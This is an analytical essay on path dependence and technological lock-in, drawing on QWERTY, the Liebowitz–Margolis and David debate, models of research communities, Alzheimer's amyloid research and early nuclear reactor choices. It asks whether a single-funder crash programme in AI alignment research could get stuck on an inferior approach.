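August Dvorak patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard in 1936. Its reputation rests largely on a 1944 US Navy trial, which concluded that retraining typists on the new layout paid for itself within ten days. David repeated that figure in his 1985 article. Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and described the main trials for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

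| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75% faster after 83 hours, QWERTY group 28% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak, then compared with 10 matched QWERTY typists | Well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed; QWERTY group then improved faster |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours |
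| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |

The Navy's experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. According to the Reason article, averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 trial, reported that the Navy's experimenter was Dvorak himself, who owned the patent. The Library of Congress (2023) still repeated the Navy's figure, a gain of about 74 per cent, in a blog post on the history of the keyboard.

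Strong's trial was more careful, though it had only ten typists in each group. It compared two ways of using an experienced QWERTY typist's time, which helps an office decide whether to switch but doesn't show which keyboard a beginner should learn. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent, according to Puffert, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

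Liebowitz and Margolis are less convincing on how QWERTY won. They found that typists on other machines also did well in the speed contests of the late 1880s. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. They also argued that a manufacturer with a better keyboard could have trained typists itself. But Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when touch typing was new. David's explanation was that independent schools taught touch typing only for QWERTY. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) attributes the layout to deliberate design and intellectual property strategy. An early lead may still have decided which layout won, but the typewriter isn't an example of a large loss.

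### Owners who can profit from a switch

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticise Arthur's example of a bad outcome, in which technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast. Everyone chooses A because nobody wants to go first with B. They object that an owner of B would pay people to go first.

Suppose a company holds the patent on B and knows how the payoffs will develop, rising with every ten adopters. To make B as attractive as A, the company has to pay the first ten adopters about 6 each and the next ten about 3 each, or 90 in all. B is worth 31 to each of the last ten of 100 adopters, while A is still worth only 10 because nobody has used it. The company can therefore charge later adopters up to 840 in total.

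If somebody owns A as well, the two owners bid against each other. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of landowners competing to attract firms to two sites. They calculate that with 100 firms, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090. (Adding up the payoffs in Arthur's table gives 1,750 for B, which is still more than A's owner could spend.) For a bad technology to survive, somebody must know of a better one, and nobody can have found a way to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare.

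The argument is good when people know what B could become. But if the patent holder thinks B has only a one-in-twenty chance of improving that much, the expected income is 42, while the first ten adopters alone cost 60, so the patent holder would not pursue B. Early research on an unproven approach looks much more like this case than like a contest between two video formats.

### When is a bad outcome somebody's mistake?

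Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, based on whether people lost anything by an early choice and whether they could have foreseen the loss.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice binds people for a long time but does them no harm. For example, a factory owner may keep the same system for powering the machinery for decades, having taken that into account when choosing it.

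Second-degree path dependence begins with a choice that made sense given the evidence at the time but later turned out worse than an alternative. In *Second-degree Path Dependence*, Libecap applies the term to the settlement of the North American Great Plains in small farms that did not suit the region. He links the mistake to the cost of information and to political objectives.

In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better option that they could have known about and had a feasible way to get. Britain's small coal wagons may be an example. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulations made the railways either carry them at set rates or compensate the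 owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Puffert is cautious even about this case, because Scott did not ask whether changing the law earlier would have cost more than it saved.

Only a third-degree error is the decision-maker's fault. A director who chose the most promising approach on the available evidence may have been unlucky, and a wiser director would have chosen it too. But Liebowitz and Margolis count as available the information that somebody "has, or could obtain", and a research director can often obtain it by paying for a test.

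Suppose approach A will catch 60 per cent of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Approach B has a one in four chance of catching 90 per cent and will otherwise stall at 40 per cent. Without a test, A is the better bet, because B would catch 52.5 per cent on average. If a test could show in advance whether B will work, the director could use B if it does and A if it doesn't. That would raise the average to 67.5 per cent, 7.5 percentage points more than A alone. If that gain outweighs the test's expense and delay, skipping the test is an avoidable error, even if B would have stalled. If no such test exists, or the result would come too late, choosing A is reasonable.

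### Ignorance is the normal condition

David thought the classification excluded the problem by definition. In a third-degree case that persists today, everyone would gain by switching, even after paying all the costs of organising the switch. Rational people, he replied, would hardly stay in such a position long enough for anyone to study it. He and Arthur used "lock-in" for a stable state that a system cannot leave without some outside change, whether or not leaving would be worth the cost. That cost may itself result from an early choice that people could have made differently.

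Puffert replies that the cases David and Arthur cite typically involve imperfect foresight, so nobody could have steered towards the better outcome. Imperfect foresight is especially common with new products in untested markets. The Nobel-winning economist Kenneth Arrow had already written that Arthur's model applies where people form expectations on limited information. The shortage of proven third-degree cases is therefore weak evidence against the theory, which mostly predicts second-degree cases.

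David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, also accused his critics of circular reasoning. They inferred from the absence of a switch that no switch was worthwhile, which assumes that markets correct their mistakes. He argued that under increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose the best technology, so anyone who thinks it did should have to prove it. That is fair, but it gives no reason to presume that the market chose badly either, and a critic of a particular programme still has to show that its choice was bad.

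David's point about repairs is more useful for judging research. People usually patch a flawed system because a patch costs less than starting again, and they count each patch as progress. His example was the roughly $300 billion he expected the world to spend fixing the millennium bug, which left older software unable to handle dates after 1999. Comparing two technologies as they are today leaves out what people spent over the years making the winner tolerable. An alignment approach could become expensive in the same way if its developers responded to each new failure by adding another monitor or another round of training.

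As Puffert says, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Liebowitz and Margolis were asking whether markets had failed, while David was asking whether history had determined the outcome. Officials deciding whether to launch a crash programme have another reason to care about second-degree errors, because an honest mistake would leave AI systems just as unsafe as a negligent one. They know beforehand that they can't tell which approaches will disappoint them, but they can expect that some will, and they can pay in advance to make changing course easier.

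### Groups of four in the laboratory

We rarely know from history how the losing technology would have performed. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which option is better and can see whether people find it. Hossain and Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) with competing platforms, which are places where two types of user meet, such as auction sites. Players earned more when their platform attracted more people of the other type and fewer of their own.

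In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions. Groups of four, two of each type, played sets of 15 rounds. Everyone had to use the established platform for the first five rounds. In the other ten, each player chose between that platform and a new one, and players could not talk to each other. In one version, each player earned 7 points a round after fees if all four stayed on the established platform, which was worse, and 9 if all four moved. A player who moved alone got 1.

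Hossain and Morgan's players never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty contests, even when it had a substantial head start, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), announced that "the market always goes to the superior platform".

Heggedal and Helland recruited 108 Norwegian business students. The 48 who played with the original payoffs did nearly as well as Hossain and Morgan's players. After the eighth round, the better platform's share stayed above 80 per cent whenever players had a choice. For the other 60 students, the experimenters changed one number in the payoff table. If both players of one type and only one of the other type chose the worse platform, the player who was alone in their type there now earned 19 points after fees instead of 8. The better platform's share was then below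 30 per cent over the last ten rounds. In theory the change should have made no difference, because no group could settle into that arrangement when the fourth player would do better by joining the other three.

They also found that giving the worse platform an initial monopoly made players less likely to switch to the better one later, which contradicts the earlier result. They attribute this to players' tendency to repeat whatever had paid well rather than work out the best outcome. Something similar could happen in research. A scientist who stays with an established approach after colleagues leave may face no competition for its funding, and a few conspicuous rewards of that kind might draw others back.

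Neither experiment closely resembles a research field. Players could see the payoffs of both platforms, so nobody had to discover which one was better, and apart from a small difference in fees, moving cost them no more than staying. Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan had not created increasing returns in David's sense. Nobody in these games spent years acquiring a skill that would be useless on the other platform. The experiments mainly test whether people can coordinate a move, and changing one entry in the payoff table changed the result.

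### Which ways out does a single funder have?

In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." This matters here because a programme with one state funder would lack much of what their argument relies on.

The most obvious thing AI safety lacks is rival owners of the competing approaches. Nobody owns interpretability or formal verification as a whole, and researchers publish most of their ideas, so a team that believes in a neglected approach cannot subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. It has to persuade the programme's director, who may have chosen the rival approach. Some contractors will own particular tools, but they can profit from a long contract whether or not the tools work.

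Prices would also do little to correct a mistake. In a market, the owner of a promising new technology can offer a discount, and customers can stop paying for a product that is failing. But the director of a state programme sets each approach's budget, so funding shifts only when the director reviews the choice.

Companies, foundations and other governments could still fund whatever the programme neglected, as long as they could find people to do the work. But outside money would buy very little if the programme had hired most of the specialists and controlled access to the best models.

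Another way out is a gateway device, which lets users of one system work with a rival system. David gives the example of a converter that linked direct-current electricity supply with distant users through alternating-current networks. Thomas Edison, who had built his business on direct current, did not expect anyone to invent an efficient one. Such devices let people change part of a system without scrapping the rest. The nearest equivalents in alignment would be shared software, data and access to models, which would let a small team use resources built for the dominant approach. A single funder could require this sharing. Shared tests would help too, but they might favour the leading group's approach if that group designed them.

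Because a crash programme has a single funder, its director could also order every group to change approach in the same year, which no one in a market can do. Typists and railway companies stay with an old standard partly because each is waiting for the others to move. Britain replaced its coal wagons soon after nationalisation put them under common ownership. But the director may not want to order a change, because reversing an expensive decision means explaining the original one to the legislature, without the financial reward an entrepreneur gets for proving the market wrong.

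### What a critic has to show

To show that a past programme locked in an inferior approach, a critic has to name a rival and give evidence that it would have done better with comparable support. Pointing out that "history matters" is not enough, because every laboratory built and every researcher trained affects what a field does next. To blame the managers as well, the critic must show that they had this evidence, or could have obtained it in time for less than it was worth. The critic also has to explain why nobody corrected the mistake later, given that the programme had the authority to move everyone to another approach at once.

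A critic of a proposed programme has a somewhat easier task, because they need not know which approach is best. It would be enough to show that the managers plan to commit most of the money before they can run informative tests, and have no plan for changing course. Even then, the critic has to compare the likely loss with the benefit of moving quickly, just as avoiding a keyboard that was 5 per cent slower would not have justified delaying the typewriter by ten years.

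## How do research fields get stuck on one approach?

A research field adopts an approach gradually, mostly by training people. A laboratory that has used one method for ten years may have a dozen former doctoral students who know it well, some of whom now train students of their own. Equipment and materials for the approach build up gradually too. A biologist studying a popular protein can order the chemicals for detecting it from a catalogue, while one studying an obscure protein may spend a year making them.

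Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare methods, also tend to favour the approach that came first. Their designers usually have existing methods in mind, so a method that does something different may score badly or not fit the test. Journals and funders ask successful researchers to review papers and proposals, and most of these reviewers built their careers on the established approach. Even reviewers who aren't hostile to newcomers find it easier to see the merit of work that resembles their own. Funders also create grant categories for established subjects, and an applicant whose idea fits none of them may have nowhere to apply.

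These advantages can outlast any technical reason for them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that biologists still neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with current techniques. It lists possible causes, including a lack of earlier knowledge and materials, the pattern of grants, and the career prospects of junior researchers.

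### Why scientists commit to a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought this kind of commitment was normal and mostly useful. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for an approach that scientists in a field share and use to judge which questions and results count. Under a paradigm, scientists do what he called normal science, which resembles solving puzzles. They assume a solution exists, and when someone fails to find it, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the paradigm. They set aside results that don't fit, and start to look seriously at a replacement only when enough of these accumulate.

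Commitment to one approach speeds up work because researchers don't have to defend their foundations in every paper. They can divide a large problem into parts, build expensive equipment for a narrow question and trust each other's results. Kuhn also thought that commitment helps them notice when something is wrong, since a result can clearly contradict only a precise expectation. Nineteenth-century astronomers trusted Newton's theory so much that when Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted path, they looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They then proposed another unseen planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

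The astronomers reasoned the same way both times, and nobody could have known in advance which discrepancy would overturn the theory. A crash programme would face the same difficulty whenever its main approach produced a disappointing result. But a programme with no shared framework might spend much of its budget arguing about what counts as progress.

### How many researchers should work on the second-best idea?

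If every scientist works on the most promising approach, the field may do worse than if some try another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument formally in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). For example, suppose ten researchers can choose between approach A, which has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and approach B, which has the other 30 per cent. Each researcher on the right approach has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

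| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The best division is six researchers on A and four on B, even though all ten would agree that A is more likely to be right. The tenth researcher on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, while the first on B adds 15 points.

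Kitcher's more surprising point was that ambition can divide researchers well between approaches without a planner. Suppose the researchers on the successful approach share a prize equally. With seven people on A and three on B, each person on A expects 9.9 per cent of the prize and each person on B 8.75 per cent. Someone who moved from B to A would be one of eight and would expect only 8.72 per cent, so nobody gains by moving. Selfish researchers therefore get within about one percentage point of the best possible result. This works only if people on B can get jobs and equipment, and if the field would reward them for being right.

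The example also assumes diminishing returns to each extra researcher. If each approach needed eight people to have any chance, splitting ten researchers five and five would guarantee failure. A field would need sixteen researchers to pursue both, so for problems of this kind, a large budget makes it possible to try more than one approach.

### Can scientists share too much?

In a model that Zollman (2007) borrowed from economics, researchers have to learn the odds, which Kitcher's researchers know from the start. An old approach succeeds half the time, and a new one is either somewhat better or somewhat worse. Each researcher starts with a personal estimate of the chance that the new approach is better, and uses it if that estimate is above 50 per cent. Everyone then runs a batch of trials and revises their estimate by the standard rule of probability, using their own results and those of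 the colleagues they are connected to. If every estimate falls below 50 per cent, nobody tests the new approach again, so the whole community can get stuck on the old one even if the new one is better, as Cowan's central planner did.

Suppose five researchers put the chance that the new approach is better at 75, 65, 55, 40 and 30 per cent. The new approach actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the researchers think the rate could instead be 40 per cent. The three optimists run ten trials each and have bad luck, with six, four and three successes. If all five researchers see all 30 results, even the most optimistic estimate falls to 37 per cent, and everyone gives up on the better approach. Luck this bad happens about one time in twenty.

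If the same researchers are arranged in a ring, each sees only two neighbours' results besides their own. The most optimistic one sits between the two sceptics, who have run no trials of the new approach. The only results this optimist sees are therefore their own six successes in ten, which raise their confidence to 87 per cent. The other two optimists see each other's poor results and give up. But the remaining one keeps testing, and after two more batches with six successes each, both sceptics have estimates above 50 per cent and start testing the new approach too.

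Zollman's simulations showed that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but that it then takes longer to agree on the right answer. A government running a crash programme would normally want the faster kind of community, in which members share more of their results.

Zollman later illustrated this with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the physician Eddy Palmer failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and almost all doctors rejected the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea, a conference that accepted 90 per cent of submissions rejected their first paper, according to a University of Washington lecture. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman argued that doctors might have found the cause sooner if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if each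 theory had kept a few stubborn defenders. Other philosophers who re-examined the episode doubt that rapid communication caused the delay.

The effect also depends heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's reply, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that it appears only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of trials and little difference between the two approaches. If the three optimists above ran 100 trials each instead of ten, the chance of bad luck making them all give up would be less than one in a thousand, so sharing everything would be just as reliable, and faster.

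Early alignment research looks more like the hard case, since the field is small and its results are difficult to interpret. But nobody can measure how hard a real problem is in the model's terms, so restricting communication on this basis would be rash. In many versions of the model, a community does better if somebody keeps testing the alternatives for a while. A funder can pay people to do that and still let them publish everything.

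### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In the models, researchers change approach when their estimates change. Prominent scientists may also deter others from trying something new. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

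After a star's death, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Because the collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, the increase roughly made up for their decline within five years. The new papers were also unusually influential. The number in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

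Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer sources and rarely built on the star's papers. Few of the stars had any formal power to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders. They also found signs that close collaborators could keep outsiders away after the star's death, especially in tightly knit subfields.

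This is good evidence that talented people stay out of a field because of who leads it. It is weaker evidence that the field had been on the wrong approach, because the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn earlier work, and citations measure attention rather than truth. The result is still a warning for a crash programme, whose scientific director would be at least as intimidating as a star professor and would also control the budget.

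### Do large fields and large teams stop changing?

A crash programme would make its field much larger, and larger fields seem to change their leading ideas more slowly. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. When a field publishes about 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlates at 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

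Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known ones, and that new ideas arriving together compete for attention before any can spread. They acknowledge they can't rule out other causes, although field size still mattered after they allowed for time passing. Some of the stability of rankings in large fields may be statistical. The leading papers in a small field get few citations each year, so chance alone will reshuffle them, while a paper with thousands of citations is unlikely to lose its place by luck. Alignment research is also far smaller than electrical engineering, and even after a big programme it might still be small enough for rankings to change quickly.

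The evidence on team size is more disputed. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used a measure called the disruption index. For each paper, they counted the later papers that cite it without citing any of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only its references (R). The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), so a paper with F = 7, B = 3 and R = 10 scores 0.2. A high score suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on, while a negative score suggests that it developed that work further.

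Across more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. This might be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants write what they expect cautious reviewers to like, or because teams have to stick to a plan once a funder has approved it.

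Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the main result comes from the way the index works. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to also cite something on it, which lowers the disruption score regardless of the paper's content. When they randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under a new index that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results.

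Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that the new index confuses the two kinds of work. One of their examples is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that reported creating a new state of matter in sodium atoms, soon after another group had done so in rubidium. This follow-up scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. They also found that, among papers with equal numbers of references, team papers were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the 5 per cent that most strongly develop earlier work.

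That defence shows that large teams do more consolidating work, but a test at the bottom of the scale can't show the other half of the original claim, that small teams do more of the work that replaces old ideas. The argument also affects the results for which Chu and Evans used the old index, but not the rankings and citation shares above. A government shouldn't reject a large programme on this evidence, particularly since it could divide a large budget among many small teams.

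### The price of a change of subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what it would cost a funder to get scientists to work on a neglected approach, based on how they responded to NIH calls for research on particular topics. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million. Scientists were much more likely to apply if the topic was close to what they already did, and the size of the budget mattered far less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

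In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers estimates that it takes about $4 million in expected funding to get a scientist to change their research by 30 per cent, more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. He also compared grant winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who missed out because of unrelated budget limits. Winners moved towards the funder's topic, but the difference between the groups disappeared after four or five years.

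At $4 million each, moving 250 scientists would cost $1 billion. A crash programme could afford that, while a fund like Britain's Alignment Project, which gives grants of up to £1 million, would mostly attract people already close to the subject. The money also pays for research, and Myers found that targeted calls may attract scientists productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. His estimates come from biomedical laboratories with specialised equipment and staff, so a mathematician or programmer might move for much less.

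A director who had chosen the wrong approach would have to pay the same price to move everyone again. Myers points out that funders almost never pay scientists just to retrain or change their laboratory's focus, so researchers have to promise results in a new subject before they have learned it.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Critics of Alzheimer's research say that the field spent decades locked into one theory, although no government ran a crash programme. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in the journal *Science* that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease, leading to tangles of another protein, tau, and then to the death of nerve cells and dementia. If they were right, a drug that removed amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the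 disease.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health publication STAT that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had held back work on alternatives. Scientists who suspected infections, inflammation or other causes told her that journals had rejected their papers, funders had refused them grants and companies had declined to invest. Meanwhile, one anti-amyloid drug after another failed in large trials. Patients who took semagacestat, which reduced amyloid production, did worse than those on a placebo. In 2024 *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images, though other evidence had also supported the hypothesis.

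Defenders reply that scientists converged on amyloid because the evidence for it was unusually good. Rare mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein, or in genes for the enzyme that cuts it, cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the parent protein's gene, usually develop plaques by about 40. Another mutation, found in Icelanders, reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease. Defenders said the trials failed because the drugs removed too little amyloid or were given too late. They could have been right or wrong about this, like the astronomers who looked for a new planet.

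Later drugs that removed much more amyloid did slow the disease. In the main trial of lecanemab, which had 1,795 participants with early Alzheimer's, patients on the drug declined 27 per cent less over 18 months than those on a placebo. Donanemab slowed decline by 22 to 29 per cent across all 1,736 participants in its main trial, depending on the scale used to measure decline. The American drug regulator gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. The trial results are strong evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease.

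The benefits are small, however. Lecanemab made a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which many doctors think patients and families would not notice. Brain swelling appeared on scans of about one patient in eight on lecanemab and one in four on donanemab, usually without symptoms but occasionally with fatal results. Treating people earlier might work better. In a 2025 report, people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations who had taken another antibody, gantenerumab, for an average of eight years while they had no symptoms had about half the expected risk of developing them. But there were only 22 people in that group, and the study had no randomised comparison.

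Critics of the focus on amyloid have yet to identify an approach that would have done better with the same support. None of the alternatives has produced a drug that clearly slows Alzheimer's. Researchers hoped that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, would help through its effects on inflammation and metabolism, but it failed to slow decline in two trials with about 3,800 participants, reported in November 2025. One failure doesn't show that the alternatives are worse, since they had decades less money and work behind them. It is therefore unproven that the field locked in an inferior approach. The complaint that it neglected other causes for too long is more convincing, and that neglect may have delayed progress by years even if amyloid was the most promising single approach. The field has also broadened without a revolution, and by 2025 most of the Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials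 were aimed at something other than amyloid.

### Is one funder worse than many?

Alzheimer's researchers could apply to the NIH, charities, foreign governments and drug companies, but the excluded scientists reported rejections from all of them. Having many funders protects an unusual idea only if each judges it independently. If ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of backing a proposal and decide separately, the chance that at least one backs it is about 65 per cent. If all ten rely on the same few experts and so make the same decision, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A single director can raise it to 100 per cent by reserving money for unpopular approaches, or reduce it to zero by funding only one favoured approach.

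Central control makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely, but it can also make changing course easier. *How research agendas are framed* (O'Kane, Mangematin and colleagues, 2024) followed two New Zealand research teams for seven years. The team whose leader set the agenda alone could redirect it more efficiently, while the team that decided together found it harder to depart from earlier decisions. Two teams are very little evidence about a national programme, and a leader who can redirect people still has to notice the mistake.

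Researchers may find it harder to notice that their field is stuck when they all work in the same way. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a comparison of scientific communities that published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to hold up in later experiments, because the original experiments had not been independent. Shared software and data would make it easier to work on a neglected approach, but could also spread the same error to every group that used them. A theoretical model in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) suggests a compromise. In the model, closely connected groups with only weak links between them keep different options in use, and do much better than a population with only close connections.

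A funder that doesn't trust its experts to recognise a good unusual idea can leave some of the choice to chance. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated a central funder choosing among projects whose value nobody knew in advance. When the range of possible projects was large, a method that included random selection did significantly better than peer review alone. The European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have drawn lots among proposals above a minimum standard, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). But a funder using a simple draw can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds.

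A single funder is more likely to get a field stuck on one approach than many independent funders are, but not obviously more likely than many funders who consult the same people. In a small, specialised field, funders usually do consult the same people, because only a few dozen may know enough to review the work.

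## What happened when the choice of nuclear reactor was rushed?

Nuclear power is probably the closest historical case to the lock-in that people fear in AI safety. Governments paid for most of the early research and wanted results quickly, and within about 20 years one kind of reactor had taken almost the whole market. Cowan argued in a 1990 history of the competition that the light-water reactor won largely because the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines, and that some of its rivals may have been better.

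A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, but they come out too fast to do so efficiently. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons down. They also need a coolant, a fluid that carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Water is cheap and familiar, but it absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and very pure graphite absorb far fewer neutrons, so reactors that use either as a moderator can run on natural uranium.

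| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Operating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | 350 |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | 46 |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide gas | 8 |
| Fast breeder | None | Usually liquid sodium | 2 |

Engineers can combine moderators, coolants and fuels in many ways. According to Cowan, they thought in 1955 that about 100 types of reactor were possible, and by 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market and only Canada's heavy-water design remained a potential competitor, according to a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

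Light-water reactors still dominate. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 417 operating reactors in its *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*. Light-water reactors make up 84 per cent of them and 90 per cent of their capacity. Of the 62 reactors in the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025), 57 are light-water reactors and one uses heavy water.

### A reactor for a submarine

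After the Second World War, the navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover to Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, to find out whether a reactor could power a ship. Cowan dates Rickover's preference for light water to 1946. The nuclear engineer Touran reports in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020) that Rickover at first preferred a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised to be more efficient and had silent pumps.

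Rickover ran projects for a water-cooled reactor and a sodium-cooled reactor side by side. Oak Ridge scientists had suggested water because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in it as in graphite, so the reactor could be small enough for a submarine. Naval engineers also knew how to work with water. Rickover believed whoever built nuclear engines first would rule the seas. Against the advice of most experts, he skipped the cheap pilot model and built a full-scale prototype in Idaho while a shipyard in Connecticut was building the submarine. The prototype reached full power in May 1953, and the USS *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955.

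The same schedule worked badly for the sodium-cooled reactor. The prototype leaked because the sodium was incompatible with the steel in its superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam. The navy was building the submarine *Seawolf* at the same time, and its power plant leaked too. Engineers bypassed the faulty part, and *Seawolf* ran at reduced efficiency until the navy replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

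The navy tested two approaches on full-size machines and had good reasons to choose water as the coolant, but it was looking for the reactor that worked best in a submarine. A power station on land has plenty of room, and its owner cares mostly about the cost of electricity. A crash programme for alignment would take a similar risk if it adopted a method that companies had refined for another purpose, such as making chatbots pleasant to use.

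### From aircraft carrier to power station

Cowan traces the hurry in the American civilian reactor programme to the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in August 1949. One early effect was that civilian research lost a reactor project. General Electric (GE) had been trying to develop the world's first economic civilian power reactor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear research. In April 1950 the project moved to the navy, where it became *Seawolf*'s prototype, partly because it was proving harder than expected and partly because tension with the Soviet Union gave submarines priority.

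Members of Congress also worried about falling behind other countries in civilian nuclear power. In 1953 Britain approved a large nuclear power station at Calder Hall, which opened in 1956. The Americans wanted a large plant of their own, and President Eisenhower had just stopped funding a troubled reactor project for an aircraft carrier. The AEC turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

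Light-water reactors were the obvious choice for anyone in a hurry, because engineers on the submarine programme had already developed sealed pumps and valves that could work in a reactor and had learned how to weld its thick steel pipes. Builders of another type would first have had to solve their own versions of these problems.

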